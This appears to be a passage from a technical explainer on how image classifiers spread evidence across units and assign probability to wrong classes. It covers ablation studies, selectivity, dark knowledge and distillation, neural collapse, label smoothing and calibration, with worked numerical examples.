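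The chance level is 50% rather than 1 in 365 because the score is the average of the share of ski resorts accepted and the share of other scenes rejected. A program that always answers "no" accepts no ski resorts and rejects all other scenes, so it scores ½ (0 + 1) = 50%. A program that ignores the picture and answers "yes" with probability q accepts a share q of the ski resorts and rejects 1 − q of the other scenes, so it also scores 50%.

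| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units account for more than half of the network's advantage over chance in recognising ski resorts, and 20 account for almost all of it. If the network hardly ever mistook another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of the ski resorts with all its units, 28% without the top four and 7% without the top 20. With only the top 20 units, the network keeps most of its ability to separate ski resorts from other scenes, but it can no longer name most of those other scenes. The pattern holds across the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units lowers its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers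 it by only 3.6 points.

These groups of 20 must overlap, because 365 classes with 20 places each make 7,300 places for only 512 units. The average unit is therefore in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Units among the top four for many classes also tended to match a recognisable concept most closely. Snow, for instance, is useful evidence for more than one kind of scene.

A similar concentration appears in ResNet-50. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) selects units by their contribution to the output instead of by their activation. A very active unit can lower a logit or hardly affect it. In its simplest form, a contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. For a unit in the final layer, this product is w_(c,k) · h_k.

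Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of units that act together. Removing 2% of the units, chosen from the two groups most associated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, they could stop the network from recognizing a class by removing fewer units when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Ablation worked less well in a vision transformer, though Melander and colleagues caution that they tried only a simple adaptation of the method.

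Units that count against a class are also part of the evidence. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, projected the activity of deep units back into pixels for photographs of birds and pets. Together, the units with positive weights for the predicted class produced an image of both the animal and its background, and so did the units with negative weights. When Shu added the two images, much of the background cancelled and the animal stood out. Some of the shared background may come from the method, since the projection passes back through earlier layers whose activity depends on the whole scene. But if Shu's account is right, the focus on the animal comes from combining the units and can't be found by inspecting them separately.

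### Training networks to do without selective units

How much a network relies on one unit depends partly on its training. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random fraction of the units at every step. Morcos and colleagues removed units from digit-classifying networks trained with dropout, and found that training accuracy fell little until they had removed about the same fraction. After that, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly. The researchers suggest that such a network can keep just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout.

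Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Overall accuracy was 2 points lower. Removing units from the layer below did more class-specific damage than before, so dropout seems to have moved some of the specialisation rather than eliminated it. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of units during training, made networks more resistant to ablation and lowered the selectivity of their units.

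Other training methods can make a network depend more on a few units. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compares small fully connected networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights. All started above 90% accuracy. Removing the 40 units that contributed most left the network without a penalty at 50% accuracy, while the accuracy of the penalised networks fell further. The penalties had produced a few hubs that contributed heavily to several functions.

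In all these experiments, the networks were free to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether they need such units at all. Ablation can't answer this, because it removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the selectivity index to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity of the units)

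A negative α penalises selective units during training and a positive α rewards them. In an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties eventually reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20.

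Rewarding selectivity lowered the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. So units that respond to a single class aren't necessary for good performance, and too many of them can be harmful.

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity if combinations of units became as selective as single units had been. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combination of units. The highest selectivity they could find also fell as the penalty grew, so training had mostly suppressed selectivity instead of moving it into combinations. But the highest selectivity barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may limit the penalty's effect.

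This is consistent with the ski-resort experiment. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to classify without highly selective units, while Bau and colleagues showed that an ordinary network uses particular units for particular classes. The index also measures selectivity for classes, and a unit that responds specifically to snow can still be active in several classes.

### The dispute over "object detectors"

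Bau and colleagues call some units object detectors. One responds to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway". They tested this unit on ImageNet, which the network hadn't seen in training, and counted a picture as an aeroplane if it activated the unit above a fixed threshold. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) object to the name "object detector". One of their main examples is a unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, and its selectivity index is 0.92. It counts as a Monarch detector under an earlier standard, which requires 75% of the top pictures to share an object. But the dataset has 1,241 correctly classified Monarch pictures, so a threshold high enough to select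 only the top 60 misses about 95% of them, and 72 Monarch pictures don't activate the unit at all.

A lower activation threshold accepts more Monarchs but also more other pictures. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised informedness, which is the share of Monarchs accepted plus the share of other pictures rejected, minus 1. At this threshold, more than 99% of the accepted pictures weren't Monarchs.

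Much of that figure reflects the rarity of Monarchs, which make up about 0.17% of the pictures. A test that accepted every Monarch and only 2% of the other pictures would still be wrong in about 92% of the cases it accepted. The unit's informedness was 0.82, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%. That is higher than the aeroplane unit's score, although the classes differ. The unit therefore carries considerable information about Monarchs, but a later layer that relied on it alone would be wrong for most of the pictures it labelled as Monarchs.

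Gale and colleagues accept that the dispute is partly about words. They suggest a reasonable standard: a detector should respond strongly to most pictures of its object, and most of its strong responses should be to that object. The Monarch unit does not meet this standard. They read the ablation results of Zhou and colleagues as evidence that units respond to features weakly correlated with an object category, such as a pattern more common on Monarchs than elsewhere.

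Another test is to erase an object from a photograph and keep the rest. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe units, does this with an image generator. When the generator erased a volcano, the activation of a ResNet-50 unit with that label dropped to nearly zero, and the same happened to another unit when a steam train was erased. In these photographs, the object or something removed with it caused the unit's high activation. The generator sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artifacts. The test also doesn't measure how often the unit misses other volcanoes or responds to something else, which is what Gale and colleagues were asking.

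### What ablation cannot show

If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit may be useless, or another unit may be doing the same job. Suppose units A and B both have activation 1 and a later unit computes max(A, B). Removing either one leaves the result at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0, so testing one unit at a time would make both seem unimportant. If the later unit instead computes max(A + B − 1, 0), removing either one reduces the result from 1 to 0, and each seems responsible for all of it. The effects of single removals therefore don't always add up to the effect of removing the group.

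In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues removed a random half of the units in one layer of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and repeated this 100 times. Recognition worsened most for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3, even though both were equally easy to separate from the other digits in the original data. The network may use more units for 7, or it may have more spare copies of the information about 3. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

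Redundancy can also hide the importance of selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite 2018 work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who found that selective units appeared no more important than others when units were removed one at a time, but mildly beneficial when units were removed in groups. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier reads 9,216 units in a language model to recognise text written by AI. Disabling between 53 and 92 units that had seemed the most informative made almost no difference for five of the six text generators tested, because thousands of other units carried related information.

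The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Zero isn't a neutral choice if the unit is normally active, since later layers may never have received that input in training. The usual alternative is the unit's average activation, but this measures only the effect of the unit's deviation from its average. If unit 1 of the ten-unit classifier had an average activation of 1 over all pictures, replacing its output with the average would change nothing for the cat picture, whereas setting it to zero reduces the margin by 0.4.

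A unit's average output can be an unnatural replacement value too. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that ReLU makes zero a common output, while a unit that usually outputs zero and occasionally outputs a large value may rarely be near its average. Some of the damage in any ablation experiment may therefore come from unusual input to later layers rather than from the missing information.

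Retraining a network after removing parts of it tests whether the remaining parts can take over. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights rather than whole units. They removed the largest 10% of the weights in image classifiers and retrained the rest, but accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other groups of large weights. A small part of a network can therefore be hard to replace, although in a network with a million weights, 0.1% is still a thousand weights.

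Finally, most ablation experiments remove individual units, but the feature that matters may lie along a direction across many units. The random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed are a weak comparison, for the same reason as in the rotation test. Leavitt and Morcos propose a better comparison. To test how a network uses curves, for example, researchers would remove single units that respond to curves, then remove the direction across units that best represents curves, and compare how much each removal impairs the classification of round objects. If removing the direction does more harm, the network relies more on the distributed feature than on any one unit.

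### How far the claim holds

In general, no single unit decides the labels of a large image classifier. Zhou and colleagues found that removing any one unit from the convolutional layers they tested lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect on a particular class can be much larger. Removing one unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The test set has 200 pictures per class, so that unit was necessary for labelling about 100 of the waterfall pictures correctly.

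A unit can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. Removing the waterfall unit changed the labels of those pictures only because the rest of the evidence left a small enough margin, as in the ten-unit classifier when cat leads by 0.3. None of these experiments found a unit that could produce the right label on its own. The smallest group that Bau and colleagues showed to be nearly sufficient for a class had 20 units, about 4% of the layer, and the task was only to distinguish that class from the rest.

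## Why wrong classes receive some of the probability

Most labels depend on evidence from many units, and many of those units also count towards other classes. People often use this overlap to explain why wrong classes receive some of the probability. On this account, cats and dogs both have fur and ears, so a picture of a cat activates units that count towards "dog", and "dog" receives part of the probability.

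This argument conflates the claim that wrong classes get any probability at all, such as truck's 0.5% in the ten-unit classifier, with the claim that certain wrong classes get much more than others, as dog does with 26.8%. Shared features help explain the second claim but aren't needed for the first.

### What softmax does without shared features

Softmax gives every class a positive probability however the network represents its features, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. (Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero.) Suppose we replace the ten units with three, each connected only to its own class with a weight of 1. A picture that activates the cat unit at 5 and leaves the other two at 0 gives logits of 5, 0 and 0. Cat shares no units with dog or truck, but dog and truck still get a probability of 0.7% each.

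Dedicated units can reproduce the original probabilities. If their activations are 5, 4 and 0, every logit is 1 higher than in the ten-unit classifier, but the probabilities are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the final layer is distributed.

A distributed code can also give the wrong classes almost no probability. Multiplying all the weights of the ten-unit classifier by 10 makes every margin ten times as large without changing the units or how the classes share them.

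| Classifier | Logits | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shared units | 4, 3, −1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| One unit per class | 5, 0, 0 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One unit per class | 5, 4, 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| Ten shared units, weights × 10 | 40, 30, −10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 10⁻²⁰% |

So spread-out features are neither necessary nor sufficient for wrong classes to get a noticeable share.

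The number of classes matters too. If the correct class leads each of the C − 1 others by the same margin m, its probability is

p_correct = 1 / (1 + (C − 1) · exp(−m))

If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by 5, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 98.7% when there are three classes but only 12.9% when there are 1,000. In the second case, the wrong classes together receive 87%, although each receives less than 0.1%. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes to give the correct class 99%, its logit must exceed every other logit by about 11.5.

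Real networks don't fit the simple argument well either. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) counted the features that networks use on single images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They took the 50 directions along which each network's final activation vectors vary most, matched similar directions across networks, and treated a feature as used when its activation passed a threshold. Images classified with high confidence activated more features than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using many features spread the probability out. They suggest that telling a beaver from an otter takes several features that together rule out the alternatives. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 that found the reverse relationship, so there is probably no general rule.

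### How shared features pick out a wrong class

On the cat picture, dog's logit is 4 higher than truck's. Units 1 to 6, which favour cat, supply 6 · (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.8 of this lead, and units 7 to 10 supply the other 2.2. If dog's weight from each of the first six units were −0.1, the same as truck's, dog's logit would fall from 3 to 1.2 and its probability from 26.8% to 5.7%. Most of dog's probability therefore depends on evidence it shares with cat.

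The usual measure of such overlap between two class vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Cosines between class vectors can be misleading. Adding the same vector u to all class vectors raises every logit by u · h, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly change the cosines. In the ten-unit classifier, the cosine is 0.59 for cat and dog and −0.85 for cat and truck. After adding 1 to every weight, the logits are 14, 13 and 9 and the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines are 0.96 for cat and dog and 0.99 for cat and truck, so truck is now closer to cat than dog is by this measure.

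Subtracting the mean of the class vectors first removes this ambiguity. The mean is 0.233 for each of units 1 to 6 and 0.15 for each of units 7 to 10, which leaves

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred weight from each of units 1 to 6 | 0.367 | −0.033 | −0.333 |
| Centred weight from each of units 7 to 10 | −0.05 | 0.3 | −0.25 |

The cosines are then −0.24 for cat and dog and −0.79 for cat and truck. Both are negative because centred vectors add up to zero and so can't all point in similar directions. Three evenly spaced vectors of equal length would have cosines of −0.5, so cat is closer to dog and further from truck than it would be with even spacing.

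In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019) computed cosines between the class vectors of a CIFAR-10 network without subtracting the mean, and judged the similarities meaningful. Not subtracting it may do little harm in an ordinary network. The gradient for a class vector is (p_c − y_c) · h, and the errors p_c − y_c add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class vectors. Their mean stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. Other training methods don't guarantee this, and subtracting the mean takes almost no computation.

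The cosines describe classes, though, and the probabilities also depend on the image. Here are three invented pictures of cats, all run through the original ten-unit classifier:

| Picture | Units 1 to 6 | Units 7 to 10 | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 90.4% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 57.3% | 42.4% | 0.3% |

The class vectors are the same each time, but dog's share varies from 8% to 42%.

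### Two handwritten digits

Real networks vary in the same way. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, present DarkSight, a method that places images on a flat map so that images with similar probabilities lie close together. They applied it to LeNet, an early convolutional network, which classified 98.23% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Two of the digits near the edges of their groups had these probabilities:

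| Most probable digit | Main rivals | All remaining digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (52%) | 0 (44%) | 4% |
| 2 (52%) | 0 (16%), 9 (12%), 3 (11%), 8 (8%) | 1% |

The most probable digit has the same probability in both rows, but the margins are very different. In the first, 5 leads 0 by log(0.52/0.44) ≈ 0.17, so a slight change in the evidence would reverse the order. In the second, 2 leads its nearest rival by about 1.2, and four other digits share most of the rest. (Xu and colleagues picked these digits because they are atypical. Most MNIST digits get a confident answer.)

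In a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found a chain of images along which the top answer changes gradually from "plane" to "bird". The network was uncertain between the two for 38 of these images. Animals and vehicles otherwise formed separate groups. Birds and planes were probably the exception because both have wings and often appear against the sky. The network learns similarities from what is visible in the training pictures, and these don't always match the categories people would use.

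### Dark knowledge and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong classes contain much of what it has learned. They point out that a network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Researchers call this information dark knowledge.

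"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a confident network that assigns one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. For a different 2, it may be the other way round. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio of 1,000 to 1 shows which digit the 2 resembles more.

To make such differences usable, Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

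p_c(T) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. Every margin is divided by T, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For the cat picture:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 37.7% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 36.6% | 34.8% | 28.5% |

At a temperature of 20, the 3 in the example above would be about half as probable as the 2, and the 7 about a third as probable. Changing the temperature can therefore make the wrong classes' share of the probability much larger or smaller without changing any feature in the network.

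Hinton and colleagues used this to train a small network (the student) on the softened probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), a method they call distillation. Both were fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The student made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

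Their next experiment is better evidence that the wrong-class probabilities carry information. They removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, so all it could learn about 3s came from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s. Most of these errors arose because its bias for "3" was much too low, and after the researchers raised that one number, it got 98.6% of the 3s right. (They chose the new bias using the test set, so the exact figure is somewhat flattering.)

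Some differences between tiny probabilities are meaningless. When a wrong class has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the gradient on its logit is just as small, so training barely affects that logit. Hinton and colleagues warn that very negative logits could be noisy for this reason. When they shrank the student network to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. Lower temperatures give less weight to the most negative logits, so this result suggests that a small network learns better when it ignores them.

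Kang and Kim compared 20 students with 20 networks of the same design trained only on labels to see how distillation changes a student's features. The ordinary networks used about 71 features per image and the students about 60, close to the teachers' 59. The students relied less on features that occur in only a few images and more on features that recur across the dataset. Kang and Kim conclude that students classify with a more compact set of features. However, they counted a feature if any of the 20 networks in a group used it on that image, so the lower count could also mean that the students resemble one another more.

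### Whether networks agree on the wrong classes

If the wrong-class probabilities reflect real similarities in the pictures, different networks should favour the same wrong classes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested this with networks of different sizes in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*. All the networks gave more probability to "oak" and "willow" than to "palm" on pictures of maples from CIFAR-100. The researchers also ranked the ten classes by logit on each training picture for a series of CIFAR-10 networks, then compared the networks' rankings. Almost all the rank correlations were above 0.85.

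Part of this agreement is trivial, since trained networks nearly always put the correct class first on their training pictures. But that alone would give a correlation of only about 0.27 if the other nine classes were in random order. Most of the agreement must therefore come from how the networks order the wrong classes.

For each CIFAR-100 class, Kang and Kim averaged the probabilities that a 152-layer teacher gave to the wrong classes on test pictures, and compared them with how often an independently trained 18-layer network chose each wrong class. The correlation was about 0.85, but the overlap between the two patterns, measured like the IoU score for units, was only 0.38. So a network's wrong-class probabilities are a good guide to which classes another network will confuse, but a poorer guide to how often.

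These are averages over a whole class, which can hide variation like that between cat pictures A, B and C. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, separate the two by writing the network's output for an image x of class c as

f(x) = μ_c + δ(x)

Here μ_c is the average output for the class and δ(x) is image x's deviation from that average. The average probability for dog across the three cat pictures is 25.8%, and the deviations from it are +1.0, −17.6 and +16.6 percentage points.

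In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the class averages showed similarities among the animals and also between "bird" and "airplane", the same exception that Xu and colleagues found. The network also learned image-specific deviations, whose size depended on the training method, and some methods nearly eliminated them.

The average depends on features that most cats share with dogs, and the deviation depends on how strongly this cat shows them.

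### Pictures with two objects

A wrong class can also receive probability because the picture contains an object of that class. A photograph labelled "cat" may show a truck behind the cat, which is evidence for "truck" whether or not the two classes share any features.

This is easiest to follow in BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) describe in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes an image in small patches, at most 33 pixels wide in the largest version. It computes logits for each patch separately, averages them over all patches, and then applies softmax once. Each piece of evidence therefore comes from a known patch, unlike in an ordinary ResNet. Despite this restriction, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet test images.

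Suppose that each patch of a cat gives logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, and each patch of a truck gives 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 8 for truck. If a cat and a truck each fill half the picture, the average logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 4 for truck. After the softmax, cat and truck get 46.8% each, and dog gets 6.3% although there is no dog in the picture. Truck's share comes from a second object, and dog's comes from features that dogs share with cats.

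If the cat fills 60% of the picture instead, the averages are 4.8, 2.4 and 3.2, and the probabilities are 77.4% for cat and 15.6% for truck. The probabilities don't match the areas because softmax takes exponentials of the averages. Two objects split the probability about evenly only when their total evidence is nearly equal, and when each patch gives stronger evidence, a smaller difference in area is enough to make the split uneven.

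One of Brendel and Bethge's photographs comes close to this case. It is labelled "cleaver", but the network classified it as "granny smith", a green apple. The evidence came from a second object, pieces of green cucumber at the top of the picture, whose edges look like those of an apple in a small patch. VGG-16 also misclassified the picture.

Some ordinary networks come close to simply adding up patches. The logits of the largest BagNet had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge also masked several separate patches, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a logit add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved much the same for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches. The additive account of a cat and a truck is therefore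 a reasonable approximation for VGG-16 and a rougher one for the deeper networks.

### Neural collapse

So far, the wrong classes have received different probabilities because some share more features with the correct class than others. A hard case for this account is a network that has thousands of shared units but gives every wrong class the same probability.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examines what happens when training continues after a network classifies almost all of its training pictures correctly. It describes four tendencies, together called neural collapse. The activation vectors of the training pictures in each class converge to their class average. The class averages, after subtracting the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart, so that every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1),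 where C is the number of classes. The class vectors line up with these averages. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest to the picture's activation vector.

When three classes are evenly spaced, as cat, dog and truck were not, the cosine between any two is −0.5. For ten evenly spaced classes it is −0.11, and for 1,000 it is −0.001, so any two classes are almost at right angles.

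The effect on the probabilities follows directly. Take a training picture of class s after complete collapse, and assume that the biases and the overall mean favour no class. Its logits are

z_s = k and z_t = −k / (C − 1) for every wrong class t

where k depends on the lengths of the vectors. Every wrong class has the same logit and so the same probability. With three classes and a margin of 5, the result is 98.7%, 0.7% and 0.7%, as in the classifier with one dedicated unit per class. Yet each class average can still involve every unit in the layer. The code for the classes is distributed, but dog no longer has any advantage over truck.

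Papyan and colleagues measured how closely three kinds of convolutional network approached this arrangement on seven datasets, including ImageNet. They trained the networks for 300 or 350 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips, and measured them on the training pictures. The results therefore don't imply that a network would assign dog and truck equal probabilities for a new picture of a cat.

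*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) supports the tendency in an idealised setting, proving that training with cross-entropy leads to the collapsed geometry from a special family of starting weights. In its model, the final activation vectors are free variables, as though the earlier layers could map any training picture to any vector. This removes the effect of the resemblance between cats and dogs, since nothing ties their activation vectors together. Even then, the loss reaches its minimum only when the weights are infinitely large, and progress slows exponentially as the logits grow. Training can also stay near other arrangements for arbitrarily long.

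Ordinary training may stop well before collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked how much activation vectors varied within a class as a ResNet-50 was trained on two image datasets, one of birds and one of faces, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of steps.

Even an apparently collapsed network can retain finer distinctions than its labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until its activation vectors seemed to have collapsed. They could still recover the original ten classes by grouping the vectors that lay closest together. The small remaining variation reflected real differences between the pictures.

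Two wrong classes whose weight vectors are at nearly equal angles to the feature vector can still receive quite different probabilities, because softmax depends on differences between logits, and these grow with the weights. If the lengths of the feature vector and each weight vector multiply to 50, a difference of 0.02 between the cosines makes the logits differ by 1, and one class is then about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

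### Hard labels, smoothed labels and training length

Training on hard labels, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, pushes the probabilities of the wrong classes towards equality because the most probable ones receive the largest corrections. For the cat picture, the correction to dog is about 55 times as large as the correction to truck. If the network can find features that separate cats from dogs, dog's advantage over truck shrinks. Cat's margins over both classes also keep growing.

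Label smoothing changes the targets. It takes a fraction α from the hard label and divides it equally among all C classes:

y_c(smoothed) = (1 − α) · y_c + α / C

With α = 0.1 and three classes, the targets are 93.3% for cat and 3.3% each for dog and truck. The gradient for the cat picture changes from −0.273, 0.268 and 0.005 to about −0.206, 0.234 and −0.028. The truck entry is now negative, so training raises the truck logit, although nothing in the picture looks like a truck.

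The smoothed targets also set a finite goal for the margin, log(1 + C(1 − α)/α), which is 3.3 for three classes and 9.1 for 1,000. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the loss in terms of margins and likewise finds that hard labels encourage them to keep growing, while smoothing holds them near a constant. Smoothing therefore gives the wrong classes more probability than long training on hard labels would, but it spreads that probability evenly among them.

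*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examined how label smoothing affects activation vectors. In an ImageNet network trained on hard labels, toy poodles and miniature poodles lay close together, and their distance from "tench", a kind of fish, varied from picture to picture. With label smoothing, the poodles formed an arc at a nearly constant distance from the tench, so the network kept almost no information about how much a given poodle resembled a fish.

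The loss showed up in distillation, where an MNIST teacher trained with label smoothing produced a less accurate student than a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout. The students' error rates were 0.91% and 0.74%, although the teacher trained with smoothing had a slightly lower error rate itself, 0.59% against 0.67%.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this conclusion, reporting that smoothing reduces the variation within a class but preserves the relations between classes. The two findings are compatible under Adelöw and colleagues' split. Smoothing can shrink the deviation δ(x), which is how this poodle differs from others, while the class average μ_c still places one kind of poodle closer to the other kind than to a fish. If the wrong classes all received equal probability, both the variation within a class and the relations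 between classes would be lost.

Longer training can have a similar effect without smoothing. Using 600 pictures of aeroplanes and dogs, Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which training picture was the input. This information rose quickly early in training, then declined slowly, and declined more with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above log 2, which is just enough to tell the two classes apart.

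Li and colleagues found that larger networks also place pictures of the same class closer together and pictures of different classes further apart. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities of related wrong classes, such as other trees when the picture shows a maple, had an average standard deviation of 0.025 in a small residual network and 0.008 in the largest network compared. The classes stayed in much the same order, so the larger network still ranked oak above palm, but with a smaller difference in probability.

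## What a partial probability says about an image

The ten-unit classifier gave "dog" 26.8% on its picture of a cat. The arithmetic behind that number is simple, but people use a phrase like "27% dog" to mean at least four things:

- Frequency: of all the pictures to which the network gives 27% "dog", 27% show dogs.
- Ambiguity: the picture itself leaves the label open, so careful people would disagree about it.
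- Lack of knowledge: the picture settles the matter, but the network hasn't learned enough to tell.
- Resemblance: the picture clearly shows a cat, and cats look somewhat like dogs.

For every pair of these readings, one can invent a case in which one is true and the other false:

| Pair | Case | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, ambiguity | 27% of a set of sharp photographs show dogs. A network ignores the pictures and gives each one 27% "dog". | Frequency | Ambiguity |
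| Frequency, lack of knowledge | The pictures are too blurred for anyone to tell cats from dogs, and 27% show dogs. The network gives each one 27%, and more training wouldn't help. | Frequency | Lack of knowledge |
| Frequency, resemblance | A network gives 27% "dog" to every picture of one dog-faced breed of cat, and to no other picture. | Resemblance | Frequency |
| Ambiguity, lack of knowledge | A sharp photograph shows a breed of cat that was missing from the training pictures. People all call it a cat. | Lack of knowledge | Ambiguity |
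| Ambiguity, resemblance | A cat sits in front of a truck, and "truck" gets 27%. | Ambiguity | Resemblance |
| Lack of knowledge, resemblance | The picture shows a kettle, and the network has to divide 100% among cat, dog and truck. | Lack of knowledge | Resemblance |

Ordinary labelled pictures are enough to check the frequency reading. Checking the other readings requires more information, such as many people's opinions about the same picture.

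### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies. The usual definition looks only at the confidence, which is the probability of the most probable class:

P(the answer is correct | the confidence is p) = p, for every p

Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct, but softmax doesn't guarantee this. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) describe a convolutional network that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. To make its scores fit the 10,000 test pictures, they had to divide the margin between the two classes by about 5.9 and shift it slightly. After this correction, a score of 99% for "vehicle" becomes about 66%.

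The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of pictures in bin m and n is the total. An invented network with 1,000 test pictures might look like this:

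| Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 68% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 500 | 95% | 91% | 4 points | 2.0 |

The ECE is 5.1 percentage points. Because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show that the network is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. Over all 1,000 pictures, the network's average confidence is 82.0% and its accuracy is 80.1%, so it looks better calibrated overall than it is within the bins.

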